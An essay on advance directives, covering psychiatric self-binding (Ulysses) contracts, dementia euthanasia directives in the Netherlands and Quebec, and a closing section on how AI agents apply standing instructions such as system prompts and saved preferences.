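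Morrison accepts early conversations with people who have a life-threatening disease, and calls them "advance disease planning" because the decisions are real and close. Sudore would call it all care planning. They disagree partly over names, but also over money. In 2022 the national quality measure for planning counted how often doctors billed for it. Medicare pays only if the conversation lasts at least 16 minutes, which would exclude the average conversation Tulsky measured, but a billing code cannot show whether the doctor listened. Morrison wanted to drop the measure. Sudore wanted to keep and broaden it, because managers at her own hospital had ignored planning until their funding depended on it. Both are probably right about the measure's effects, since managers who respond to a target also tend to meet it in the easiest way.

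Both sides favour these conversations but can't yet say much about how to hold them. Morrison told The ASCO Post that there are no good data on how much information patients want, how large a part they want doctors to play, or how to help those who would rather not hear their prognosis. Once the woman with pneumonia was frail or ill, both sides would have given her much the same advice, which was to name her son as her proxy, tell him what she could not bear, and tell him how far he could depart from what she had said. They would have disagreed about whether a clinic should have paid someone to raise these questions when she was 62 and well.

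## Binding oneself in advance against refusing psychiatric treatment

Most people who write a living will picture themselves unconscious or too ill to argue. A person with bipolar disorder, who has episodes of mania and usually of depression too, may expect to be awake and able to argue persuasively against treatment. During mania people have relentless energy, sleep little and lose their usual doubts. They may spend or give away everything they own, often without realising that they are ill. Someone who has had several such episodes may ask his doctors, while he is well, to treat him during the next one even if he refuses.

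A request of this kind is called a Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. The crew block their ears with wax, but doctors hear a patient's objections, and the patient may have a good reason for them.

### Asking for hospital at the first signs

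*Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* (Gergel and Owen, 2015) argues for self-binding using the case of P, a 48-year-old former electrician who has had about twenty hospital admissions. During one manic episode he lost his car and everything in his flat. P's family recognise the early symptoms and often report them to his mental health team, but by then he no longer wants treatment. He also still seems to be in control, so he usually falls short of the threshold for compulsory treatment in England, and the team waits while he gets worse. For three years P has asked for compulsory treatment as soon as an episode begins, "even if I seem to still have some control", although he hates being in hospital against his will and knows he will hate it next time.

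Before anyone can act on his request, P has to name the warning signs. His list includes fast speech, irritability, grandiosity, "bible-bashing", going travelling and talking about philosophical questions. He can also specify how many of them must appear before his team responds. In Gergel and Owen's design, the team then offers him the treatment he chose when he was well. If he refuses, they immediately assess whether he has lost the capacity to decide about treatment, using his list as evidence.

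The doctors may detain P only if he lacks capacity, and they may then give him the treatment that he and his clinician agreed on. A tribunal or court oversees the detention. P can suggest how long it should last, what to try if the first treatment fails and how to tell that he has recovered, but the doctors need not follow these suggestions. He can change or cancel the directive only while he has capacity.

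Even well-chosen signs of illness can mislead, since healthy people also travel and talk about philosophy. Gergel and Owen mention a Dutch directive that allowed doctors to detain a woman with bipolar disorder for six weeks if she showed two of eight signs, which included unusual spending, buying presents and inviting people to dinner.

Suppose, using invented figures, that mania begins in two months out of sixty, and that the warning signs appear in 90 percent of those months and 5 percent of the others. Over five years, the signs would appear about 1.8 times because of mania and 2.9 times for other reasons, so most alarms would be false. If the patient required more signs, suppose the directive would catch only 80 percent of real episodes but raise false alarms in only 1 percent of ordinary months. Nearly three-quarters of alarms would then be real. But the team would have to wait longer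 for the extra signs to appear, and the purpose of the directive is to get the patient help early.

### How the idea reached the law

Americans tried self-binding long before the term existed. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* (Appel, 2024) describes an 1857 New York law that let people with drinking problems commit themselves to an asylum for a year. When one patient, Walter Baker, wanted to leave early, a court ordered his release. Until recently, American courts tended to regard such agreements as a kind of self-enslavement.

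The academic debate began in the early 1980s. "Can a subject consent to a 'Ulysses contract'?", a case discussion by Winston and three colleagues published in 1982 in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, helped to make the name current. Lawmakers still have to decide whether consent that a patient gave when well can count once she objects. In Minnesota, which passed a law on psychiatric advance directives in 1991, patients can consent in advance to intrusive treatment, but if they refuse when the time comes, a court still holds the usual hearing.

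A psychiatric advance directive can also refuse treatment. In 1999 Nancy Hargrave, who had schizophrenia, refused all antipsychotic drugs in advance. A federal appeals court held that Vermont could not exclude patients like her from the protection it gave other people's directives. Appel thinks the ruling changed little in practice. Countries therefore have to decide both whether patients can refuse psychiatric treatment in advance and whether they can request it even if they later object.

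| Country | Refusing psychiatric treatment in advance | Requesting compulsory treatment in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Doctors can override the refusal if the patient meets the criteria for compulsory treatment | Legal since 2008; a judge must authorise treatment |
| Germany | Binding, even while the patient is in compulsory detention | No legal framework |
| England and Wales | Not binding for mental illness after admission under the Mental Health Act 1983 | No binding form; a 2025 Act provides for written statements of wishes |

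In the Netherlands, the law allowed compulsory treatment only when there was immediate danger, so patients' organisations asked for self-binding as a way to secure treatment sooner. Gloeckler and Scholten (2025), in *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, set out the current rules. Someone must assess the patient's capacity when she writes the directive. She has to state when it takes effect, what care she wants, how long compulsory treatment may last, how long the document is valid and whom to contact. Before treatment, a second, independent psychiatrist reviews the case and a judge has to authorise the treatment. She can cancel the directive only under the conditions that applied when she made it, so she cannot simply revoke it during an episode.

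These safeguards reduce mistakes but take time. Under the earlier Dutch law, authorisation could take so long that a directive was useless in a crisis, and very few people made one.

German law is almost the reverse. A valid refusal binds doctors even if treatment would be in the patient's best interests, so someone detained because he threatens others may stay in detention untreated. But Ruhr University Bochum's *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages* (2023) reports that Germany would need a legal framework before anyone could use self-binding directives. P could therefore bind doctors to withhold every antipsychotic drug, but he could not have them enforce an advance request for one. The researchers in the Bochum SALUS Project, who favour self-binding, would require both a judge's approval and a finding that the patient lacks capacity.

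Stephenson, Gergel and colleagues (2019) point out that patients in England and Wales can make binding refusals of treatment for physical illness, but not for mental illness once they are in hospital under the Mental Health Act 1983. Parliament passed a reform Act in December 2025 whose provisions on *Help and information for patients* introduce the "advance choice document", a written statement of someone's decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission or treatment for a time when they lack capacity. P could use one to ask for early admission, but these provisions do not oblige anyone to admit him, and they do not cover the period when he refuses and still has capacity.

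Under the Act, NHS bodies must arrange information about advance choice documents, and help for the people they think appropriate. Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Bill [Lords] (Seventh sitting)* (2025) records a complaint in committee that this "falls short of what is needed", and a proposal to give eligible patients a right to make a document, which did not get into the Act. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act 2025* lists changes due in February 2026, and advance choice documents are not among them. In July 2026, Dalley, Woods and Crackett still expected the government to phase in the reform over ten years (*Preparing for the Mental Health Act 2025*).

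### Autonomy on both sides of the argument

Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, read 50 articles and recorded every reason they contained for or against self-binding. The most common reason on each side was its effect on patients' autonomy, which 38 articles argued it promotes and 26 argued it diminishes. How often academics raise a reason is a poor guide to which side is right, and only seven of the articles contained any empirical evidence.

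Both claims about autonomy can be true. Detaining P reduces his autonomy if that means being able to do what he wants at the moment, but may protect it if it means living by his lasting values and plans. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that anyone thinking of signing has to decide which kind of autonomy matters more to them.

Twenty-four articles argued that self-binding improves wellbeing or prevents harm. Much of the harm in mania is financial and social, and it often happens before a patient's health is in enough danger to justify compulsory treatment. P would still have his car if someone had stopped him earlier. A self-binding directive would also give him more say over his care, since he would choose the warning signs and the treatment instead of leaving both to whoever was on duty.

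Critics reply that a patient who signs away her right to refuse gives up the liberty that made her signature valid. They borrow this argument from John Stuart Mill, who held that the state should not enforce a contract to become a slave. The comparison is strong against a directive its author can never cancel, but much weaker against one that lasts six weeks and that she can cancel when she recovers.

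Eighteen articles raised problems of personal identity, mostly by asking why a past self should have authority over a present one. P's family say he is a "different person" when manic, but he still knows who he is and remembers his life, so it would be too simple to treat the manic P as a stranger whose wishes do not count. Gergel and Owen rely instead on P's own comparison of the two states. He has lived in both many times, and whenever he recovers he takes the same view of what he did while manic.

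They also reject the common description, used by Appel, of mania as weakness of will. Someone who locks up his Christmas savings still wants to save while he is tempted to spend, so a friend might persuade him not to. P feels no such conflict when manic, so his friends have no competing desire to appeal to.

Another 18 articles raised concerns about misjudging capacity. A patient might sign when she is not well enough to, or doctors might detain her when she can still decide. Thirteen raised the concern that others would pressure patients to accept treatment. The researchers at Ruhr University Bochum recommend having a neutral person present while the patient writes the directive. Gergel and Owen are wary of giving a formal role to an outsider, who may not understand the illness, and prefer that the patient and clinician work out the directive together. The case for a neutral witness seems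 stronger, since the clinician may be the one applying the pressure, and a witness can watch for that without knowing much about the illness.

### A patient who refuses and still has capacity

Suppose P is talking fast and planning a trip, which are two of his signs. His team offers to admit him. He shows that he understands what they tell him about mania, but says that he starts a new job on Monday and would lose it if he went into hospital. The assessor finds that he still has capacity. His directive asks the team to admit him anyway.

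| Position | P refuses and has capacity | P refuses and lacks capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Gergel and Owen | Let him go | Treat him as the directive requests |
| Standing and Lawlor | Treat him if he is heading into a relapse and has not genuinely changed his mind | Treat him |
| Hallich | Outside the argument, which concerns temporary loss of competence | Doctors may treat him, but his later view decides whether they were right |

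Gergel and Owen would let P go because they hold that anyone with capacity must be free to decide. This answers the objection about slavery, but it leaves P without help at the stage when he had asked to receive it, while he seems "to still have some control".

They reply that people lose capacity in mania more often than it appears. In one study, 97 percent of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity. But those patients were already ill enough to be in hospital, so the figure is poor evidence about the first days of an episode.

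Their better argument is that P's directive would help the assessor. P's plans may sound sensible in one conversation, but an assessor who knows his history might see that he has started new jobs at the beginning of his last three episodes and lost them all. This works as long as the assessor treats P's signs as evidence to weigh. If two signs were enough to prove incapacity, the assessment would be a formality, and P would in effect have agreed to treatment while he still had capacity.

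Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, accept that result openly. They are concerned with "spiralling", the stage between being well and a full relapse, when prompt treatment may still prevent the relapse. They give four arguments for treating a patient at that stage even if he has capacity:

- Competence comes in degrees. P may pass the usual test and still be less competent than when he signed, so doctors could reasonably set a higher standard for overturning his directive.
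- The directive protects what matters most to him over his life.
- The restriction is temporary. A passer-by may stop a man from stepping onto a damaged bridge until he can find out whether the man knows about the damage.
- Doctors have a duty of care to P, so leaving him to relapse after he asked for help could wrong him as badly as treating him against his will.

Standing and Lawlor mean these arguments to work together, and the first two support each other. A tired man is less competent than a rested one, but nobody overrules him for that reason alone. If he predicted this decision and asked others not to accept it, they have a much better reason to overrule him.

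The bridge example is less helpful because asking a man whether he knows about the damage takes a moment, while P might spend weeks in hospital. P's assessor has also already established that he understands the danger. The remaining question is whether his refusal comes from the illness, and doctors may have to treat him before they know.

Standing and Lawlor try to separate spiralling from a genuine change of mind with two versions of a patient called Jack. In one, Jack has reconsidered his plan and makes an appointment to cancel his contract. In the other, the police have arrested him, he has stopped taking his medication, and he tells the psychiatrist that he no longer needs it, but he may only have a strong desire to go home. The difference is real, but it does not settle P's case, because people often reconsider a plan only when they have to carry it out, and P could not have cancelled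 his directive over a job nobody had yet offered him.

Standing and Lawlor admit that doctors will sometimes treat a patient who has truly changed his mind. To reduce the risk, they would allow a contract only after the patient has relapsed before, and only for a treatment that has already worked for him. The contract would have a time limit, and the patient could state how much restraint he would accept. These limits would make a mistake less harmful. But doctors would have to justify detaining the patient by judging that he is spiralling, and Standing and Lawlor describe the typical signs without offering a test of known reliability.

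Hallich (2024) argues in *Ulysses revisited* that a Ulysses contract authorises doctors to treat the patient during a temporary loss of competence and protects them from blame, but that whether the treatment was right depends on whether the patient consents to it afterwards. A doctor may therefore be justified in following the contract and still turn out to have acted wrongly, while a doctor who ignores it may turn out to have acted rightly. Hallich concludes that the contracts should not be morally or legally binding.

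This gives doctors no authority over P while he is competent. Even if they extended it to him, they would need to know tonight what he will think in a month. His later approval might also depend on luck. If they let him go and nothing terrible happens, he may thank them for a decision that was reckless when they made it. If they treat him, he may approve partly because weeks in hospital have worn down his resistance.

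Retrospective consent is more useful as something to predict. P has told his team after earlier episodes that compulsory treatment started too late, which is good evidence of what he will say next time. Hallich's permission would also help P once he loses capacity, even if it placed no duty on the doctors, if it let them act before he met the usual threshold.

Gergel and Owen's version is the safest to put into law first, because a mistake about P's warning signs would not by itself be enough to detain him. But it would give him less than he asked for. Standing and Lawlor's version would give him all of it, but only if doctors can recognise spiralling much more reliably than anyone has yet shown.

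### What patients want and what trials have tested

Most patients who have given an opinion like the idea of self-binding. In a UK survey about bipolar disorder that Stephenson and colleagues describe, 463 of 565 respondents (82 percent) endorsed it. Of these, 89 percent said this was because their thinking is distorted when they are unwell. Only 38 respondents believed they kept their capacity when unwell, and 26 of them did not endorse self-binding.

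The survey therefore supports Gergel and Owen's version more clearly than Standing and Lawlor's. Those who wanted to be overruled mostly wanted it because they expected to be unable to think properly, and most people who expected to keep their capacity did not want it. Appel cites a review that similarly found patients generally prefer binding directives they can revoke only while competent.

Psychiatrists may be less hostile to self-binding than one would expect. In a small Dutch study, only 2 of 17 were absolutely opposed to it. But few patients complete a psychiatric directive of any kind where the law allows it. According to Appel, most patients expect doctors to ignore or overrule their preferences, and some are afraid even to mention that they have a directive.

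The main trials tested plans in which patients set out how they would like to be treated in a crisis. In 2013 Graham Thornicroft and colleagues published a trial of joint crisis plans, which people with psychosis in England agreed with their clinicians with an independent facilitator's help. Over 18 months, 18 percent of those offered a plan were admitted compulsorily, compared with 20 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Gergel and Owen report that many teams set aside no particular time for the plans, which also met significant resistance from clinicians. The trial may therefore have partly tested a plan that staff did not take seriously.

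Aurélie Tinland and colleagues had better results in France in 2022. Peer workers, who have experienced mental illness themselves, helped people with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or bipolar disorder write directives. Within a year, 27 percent of those offered this help had a compulsory admission, compared with 40 percent of the control group. The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the document and how much from the peer worker.

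Appel also cites two meta-analyses in which crisis plans and advance statements reduced compulsory admissions by 25 and 23 percent. An American study found that people who completed a directive had half the odds of being coerced, such as by handcuffs or forced medication, over two years. But the study compared 147 people who had completed a directive with 92 who had not, and people who complete one may already get on better with their doctors.

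None of these trials tested self-binding. They tested ways to reduce compulsory admissions, whereas P is asking for one. Suppose that, without a directive, he would lose his flat and then spend 90 days in hospital. With a directive, he might spend 30 days there for a real episode and 10 for a false alarm. A trial that counted compulsory admissions would record two instead of one, even though he spent less than half as long in hospital and kept his flat. To test self-binding fairly, researchers would have to count days in detention and losses of money or housing, and ask patients afterwards whether they would sign again.

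### Learning from the last episode

P knows far more about his next crisis than the woman with pneumonia knew about hers. She had never needed a ventilator when she signed her form. He has been manic many times, knows the harm mania does him, and has already had the treatment he is asking for. An MP quoted the charity Bipolar UK in the debate on the English reform: "you use your past to plan your future." P's doctors are also less likely than hers were to meet a situation their patient did not foresee.

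P can also find out whether his directive worked. If the woman's doctors had misread her form and let her die, she could never have told them. People who lose capacity in mania often regain it in about a month, so his doctors can then ask him what he thinks of their decision. Ruhr University Bochum recommends that the patient, a relative and the doctor meet after each treatment to check whether it followed the patient's wishes, and change the directive if the patient wants to. Under the new English law, NHS bodies must consider the particular benefits of making an advance choice document within a year of leaving hospital.

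Such a meeting should cover both whether the staff followed the directive and whether P is glad that they did. The answers can differ. If the team detained him as he was leaving for his daughter's wedding, because "going travelling" was on his list, they would have done what he asked, but he would probably want to change the list.

Experience can mislead him too. If early treatment works, P never becomes fully manic, and he may conclude that he did not need it. Standing and Lawlor describe a similar mistake by Lucy, a professor of microbiology with schizophrenia. After a long time without a relapse, she decides she no longer needs her medication, stops taking it and eventually ends up living on the streets. P's team could guard against this mistake by recording what they saw before they treated him, so that he has more than his own memory to go on when he reviews the directive.

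People who have had only one episode, or none, cannot learn in this way, so their directives involve nearly as much guesswork as an ordinary living will. People who do not recover cannot learn in this way either. Someone with advancing dementia will never be able to look back and judge what others did on her instructions, and Hallich does not treat Ulysses contracts as equivalent to directives about dementia.

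## When a person with dementia no longer seems to want what they wrote

Margo had Alzheimer's disease, and a medical student remembered her as "undeniably one of the happiest people I have ever known". The philosopher Ronald Dworkin used her case to ask what doctors should do if a patient this happy had earlier asked not to live in that condition. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek and Nys, 2022) discusses his question. Suppose that Margo, while she could still decide, signed a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia. She now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

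Margo's directive is clear, her doctor has read it, and the condition it describes has occurred, but she seems to be enjoying her life. Unlike P, she will not recover, so nobody can ask her later whether her doctor was right.

### Dworkin's case for the earlier decision

Dworkin defended precedent autonomy, the claim that a person's earlier, competent decisions keep their authority after she loses capacity. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) started by asking why anyone should respect a choice that is bad for the person making it. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. If that were the only reason, a directive about dementia would deserve little respect, because the person who wrote it had never had dementia.

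Dworkin rejected that answer because we also respect choices that people do not think are good for them. We let people smoke even when they wish they didn't, and let a patient give up treatment so that someone else can have it. He thought autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values. On this view, someone who refuses treatment in advance, in case she develops dementia, is deciding what kind of life she wants to have led, so others should follow her decision. Once she has serious dementia, she can no longer direct her life by a coherent set of values. Others still owe her good care, but Dworkin thought she had lost the right to make choices against her own interests.

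Dworkin tested this view on the case of a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood but then asks for a transfusion when he will die without one. The last row of the table adds the case Dworkin wanted to settle.

| Patient's state when asking for treatment | Patient's later view | What autonomy requires, according to Dworkin |
|---|---|---|
| Competent, but now wants to live | Appalled at having had it | Treat |
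| Temporarily deranged | Appalled at having had it | Do not treat |
| Permanently demented | Will never be able to form one | Do not treat |

The Witness would regret the transfusion equally in the first two cases, so Dworkin concluded that only a competent change of mind cancels a directive. But these cases show only that regret is not enough to justify withholding treatment, and regret may still be necessary. The deranged Witness will recover and learn that his doctors did what he most feared, whereas in the third case nobody will ever recover and learn this.

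Dworkin called the consequences of his argument "austere" because doctors would have to let a patient with dementia die while she pleaded for treatment. He accepted that they might be unable to do this, and might have good reasons to treat her, but insisted that treating her would violate her autonomy. He also limited the argument to people who had made a decision about the circumstances they are now in. A family's belief that their mother would have hated this life is not enough, so the argument from precedent autonomy does not apply to most people with dementia.

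In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin added an argument about what is good for the patient. People have experiential interests, which concern how their lives feel, and critical interests, which concern what makes their lives good as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* illustrates the difference with a sailor who cares about his wooden boat. It makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake even after he dies and can no longer enjoy it. Similarly, Margo may still have a critical interest in not spending the end of her life with dementia, even though she has forgotten it. Since Dworkin ranked critical interests above experiential ones, he thought letting her die would be both what she chose and what was best for her.

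### Dresser's reply

The law professor Rebecca Dresser argued in 1986 that a decision about treatment can affect only the patient's present and future. If Margo's doctor withholds antibiotics because of the form she signed, she loses a life she enjoys, and her earlier self can't experience any benefit. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser concluded that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in life.

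Dresser's second argument is about what people know when they sign a directive. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she points out that people usually live for many years after a diagnosis of dementia and often adapt to it. She wants anyone planning ahead to learn about both the symptoms of dementia and the experiences of people who live with it.

The disability paradox supports this second argument, but better information could overcome the problem. A woman who had nursed both parents through dementia might know what she was refusing. The first argument would still apply to her, because she may be happy at 75 despite what she wrote at 60.

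*Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* (Walsh, 2020) goes further and treats dementia as a transformative experience, one that changes how a person judges her own life. On this view, Margo's new preferences are as legitimate as those someone forms on becoming a parent, and doctors should give them weight.

Wijsbek and Nys reply that people who adapt to a wheelchair take stock of their situation and revise their values, which someone with severe dementia cannot do. They quote the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who says that the patient's old values have only "disappeared beyond the horizon". Den Hartogh also says that not everyone who refuses life with dementia is afraid of suffering. For him, the prospect of happily watching the Teletubbies, a television programme for toddlers, "would not detract from the horror; it would rather be its culmination".

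This is a good answer to the claim that such people simply forecast badly, but a weaker one to Dresser's first argument. Den Hartogh shows that a person can coherently object to being happy in that way, but doctors must still decide whether the objection justifies ending the happiness. Wijsbek and Nys say that pleasant experiences give a person a reason to go on living only if she has made them part of what she values. That seems too strong, since Margo would lose months of enjoyable days.

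### What a person with dementia can still value

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska disagrees with Dworkin. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, she argues that people with dementia can still have critical interests and questions whether they have lost the capacity for autonomy. She explains in the encyclopedia entry that Dworkin used "capacity for autonomy" to cover both the ability to value something and the ability to act on one's values in a complicated world.

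Alzheimer's disease often damages the second ability first. A woman in the middle stages may care a great deal about her family, or believe that she should help others, but be too forgetful to work out how. Jaworska thinks the ability to value is what matters. As long as the woman has it, her present values should govern her care, and her surrogate should help her act on them. If she once prized independence above everything and now cares only about her daughter's visits, the visits should guide her care.

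To apply this to Margo, a nurse might look for signs that she thinks some things are worth doing even when they are unpleasant, such as comforting another resident who has shouted at her. Her smiles are not enough, because someone can enjoy music without valuing anything in Jaworska's sense. Signs of valuing will often be ambiguous, and a tired or frightened patient may show none on the day of the assessment.

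Seana Shiffrin, another critic of Dworkin, argues that anyone who can still make choices and control her experiences has a will that others should protect. This lower standard covers many more patients, including some whose wishes change from hour to hour.

Jaworska has also argued that survival should sometimes take priority over the directive even when the patient can no longer value anything, because a period of dementia can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life. This argument is more persuasive for a short illness than for the twelve years some people spend in a nursing home.

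### Whether she is still the same person

A more radical objection is that Margo, now that she has dementia, is not the person who signed the directive. The philosopher Derek Parfit developed an influential theory that someone remains the same person over time only if enough memories, intentions and other psychological ties connect the earlier and later stages. Severe dementia breaks most of these ties. If that makes Margo a different person, the directive is a stranger's instruction to let her die. Dworkin believed that identity survives even the most serious dementia, but he admitted that if it did not, he would have to abandon many of his conclusions.

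Wijsbek and Nys take their main answer from David DeGrazia, who holds that "person" describes a stage of a human being's life. A baby is not yet a person in the psychological sense, and someone with severe dementia may no longer be one, but the same human being lives through all of it. If it were not the same human being, a new one would have come into existence in the nursing home without being born. Margo's relatives visit because they believe the dementia has happened to *her*, and she was worrying about her own future when she signed the directive.

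This answer refutes the claim that the directive belongs to somebody else, but not a milder version of the objection. Jeff McMahan accepts that the same individual survives, but argues that her reasons to care about her own future weaken as her psychological ties to it weaken. If he is right, Margo's earlier wishes should count for less now than a competent patient's wishes from last week. McMahan still sides with the earlier self, partly because he thinks a severely demented patient has no strong interest in living longer. Someone who disagrees with him about that could accept his theory of identity and still give Margo the antibiotics.

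### The Dutch case

In 2016 the geriatrician Marinou Arends ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia, whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel. Dutch law lets a doctor carry out euthanasia on a written request if the patient can no longer express her will. Mrs Cornel's mother had spent twelve years in an institution with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's disease. In 2012, after her diagnosis, she asked to be given euthanasia while she was still fairly aware and "no longer able to remain at home with my husband". In 2015 she changed the timing to "when I deem the time is right".

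By the time she entered a nursing home, she could no longer judge when the time was right, so the new wording, taken literally, made the document useless. Wijsbek and Nys suggest that she wrote her instruction to fit a rule that no longer existed when Arends read it. When she revised the document, the Dutch medical association still required patients to confirm the request just before euthanasia, and her geriatrician had told her so. New guidance dropped that requirement a few months before her death.

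In the nursing home Mrs Cornel was mostly anxious, angry or in despair, and at night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She said about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But Arends asked her three times whether to help her die, and Mrs Cornel never said yes. Two independent doctors, the care team and the family agreed that she was suffering unbearably. Arends put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, and when Mrs Cornel half rose during the injections, her son-in-law laid her back down.

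A review committee found that the two versions of the request conflicted and that Arends should have stopped when the patient moved. A disciplinary board reprimanded Arends, partly because she had not tried to discuss the plan with Mrs Cornel. Arends had told the board she would have gone ahead even if Mrs Cornel had said no. An appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning. Prosecutors then charged Arends, the first doctor they had taken to court under the 2002 euthanasia law, and a district court acquitted her.

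The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) upheld the acquittal and set out how doctors should treat such requests:

- The patient must have asked specifically for euthanasia in advanced dementia, when she can no longer express her will.
- Doctors may interpret the request in the light of other evidence about what she intended.
- They must not proceed if her behaviour or words show that her condition is not the one she described.
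- She must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Dementia alone can cause such suffering.
- There is reason to consult two independent doctors instead of one.

The Court also accepted that a doctor may sedate a patient beforehand if the patient might behave unpredictably. In a second judgment, it cancelled the disciplinary warning.

The third rule gives a patient's "no" a limited role. Buijsen explains in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* that after a patient loses the ability to form a will, doctors need not treat her words as withdrawing the request, but they must treat them as evidence about her condition. Mrs Cornel's "not now" would have counted against euthanasia if she had said it because she was happy, but it would have counted for little if she had said it because she did not understand the question.

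Buijsen criticises the Court for relying on parliamentary records from about twenty years earlier and never mentioning the right to life under the European Convention on Human Rights. He thinks the Court's reading of the law may be correct but that it failed to show why.

The ruling does not settle Margo's case. Mrs Cornel was miserable, so her earlier wishes and her present interests agreed, as Wijsbek and Nys acknowledge. A contented patient would not meet the requirement of unbearable suffering.

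Such cases were rare before the ruling. Dutch doctors reported 947 cases of euthanasia involving dementia from 2012 to 2019, and according to Buijsen, 14 of them were based on a written directive. In the others, the patient could presumably still ask for euthanasia herself. Someone who doubts that a doctor will act on her directive has a reason to ask while she still can, and so to die earlier than she would like.

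### Quebec's advance requests

Quebec has allowed advance requests for medical assistance in dying since October 2024. Only a person diagnosed with a serious and incurable illness that leads to incapacity can make one. With help from a doctor or specialised nurse practitioner, the patient describes in detail the clinical signs that will count as her consent once she can no longer give it. She may name a trusted person to alert staff when the signs appear, but that person does not make the decision. Two professionals must assess whether the signs are present and whether she is suffering unbearably. If she shows that she refuses, they must respect that.

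Canada's federal Criminal Code still prohibited the practice. Quebec's prosecutors issued directives to reassure clinicians, but some clinicians remained unwilling to act. On 7 October 2026 the federal justice minister, Sean Fraser, announced that the government would soon introduce a bill to decriminalise advance requests, according to *Annonce d’Ottawa sur l’aide médicale à mourir* (2026) by AQDMD, which campaigns for assisted dying in Quebec. AQDMD welcomed the announcement and hopes other provinces will follow.

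The province's Commission sur les soins de fin de vie, which monitors assisted dying, counted 6,268 assisted deaths of all kinds between April 2024 and March 2025. Advance requests were possible for only about five months of that period, and people who make one may keep their capacity for years, so the total can't be used to predict how often doctors will act on these requests.

### What each condition protects against

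| Condition | Netherlands | Quebec |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Must mention advanced dementia; doctors may interpret the rest | Detailed clinical signs, written with professional help |
| Trusted person | Not among the Supreme Court's requirements | Optional; can alert staff |
| Present suffering | Must be unbearable | Must be unbearable |
| Present resistance | Evidence that her condition may not match the request | A refusal prevails |

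A detailed description reduces the risk that doctors will act on a vague fear of dementia. Quebec's version also partly addresses Dresser's complaint about ill-informed choices, since the patient already has the illness and has to discuss its course with a professional. That conversation might have prevented the dispute over Mrs Cornel's wording. But a patient still cannot know in advance whether she will mind the signs she lists. She may write "no longer recognises my children" and later enjoy their visits without knowing who they are.

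The requirement of present suffering protects her in that case, whatever one believes about critical interests or personal identity. But it also prevents people like den Hartogh, who object to living contentedly with dementia, from getting what they ask for.

Having a trusted person makes it more likely that the request reaches the staff. Mrs Cornel had authorised her husband and daughter to press for her wishes, and her husband told Arends about the request. But relatives can misjudge whether a patient is suffering, or can be exhausted by caring for her, so it makes sense that in Quebec the trusted person can only alert the staff.

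Quebec's rule on refusal comes closest to Shiffrin's view, because even a patient who has lost capacity can stop the procedure. But it protects her only if she has a chance to refuse, and a patient who unknowingly drinks a sedative in her coffee has none. Staff must also decide whether a patient who pulls her arm away is refusing to die or just dislikes needles. Under the Dutch approach, doctors interpret the movement, which respects the earlier request more but depends heavily on the judgement of people who have already decided to go ahead.

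These conditions would not decide whether Margo gets her antibiotics, because she refused treatment and did not ask anyone to end her life. Wijsbek and Nys would follow her refusal, because they hold that no doctor ever has a duty to kill, but that treating someone against her will always violates her autonomy. Dresser would treat her. In England the answer might depend on whether she had done anything "clearly inconsistent" with her refusal, as PW had when she said yes to a blood transfusion, and it is unclear whether enjoying life would be enough.

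Margo could have made the decision easier by writing what she wanted if she turned out to be happy. Mrs Cornel came close to this when she signed a form accepting that a doctor might act on a request she would have changed her mind about. For Dworkin, such a sentence would remove most of the doubt. It would not satisfy Dresser, who thinks the patient's present interests can outweigh what she signed, but it would show that the author had thought about a contented old age with dementia and refused it anyway.

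## How AI agents act on instructions given earlier

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages, editing files or making payments, often over many steps without a person approving each one. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. A standing instruction lets the agent make many later decisions without consulting its principal again.

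| Form | Example | What might change before the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (text from a developer that the model receives before every conversation) | "Refuse refunds after 30 days" | The manufacturer recalls a product that a customer bought 60 days ago |
| Saved preference | "Always book the cheapest flight" | The user has had surgery and can't manage a change of planes |
| Remembered approval | "You may run this script without asking" | A colleague rewrites the script |
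| Scheduled task | "Email the sales figures to the team every Friday" | A member of the team leaves for a competitor |

In each example, the agent can follow the instruction to the letter and do something its principal would have forbidden. The principal could prevent this by approving every action, but the agent would then save little time. Some products combine the two approaches. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) describe ChatGPT Wallet, in which a user saves a payment card once but reviews the merchant, the items and the total before each purchase. This works while the user is there to review the purchase. An agent that runs at night must either judge for itself whether the instruction still fits or wait until morning.

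### What the companies tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document last revised on 29 October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, a model whose instructions don't cover a case should use its own judgment while staying true to what people intend and accepting their oversight. When instructions conflict, a chain of command determines which one applies. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A new part, "consider context carefully", covers how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand what people want. On that description, the model should treat a saved preference as evidence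 of the user's wishes and weigh it with the rest of the context.

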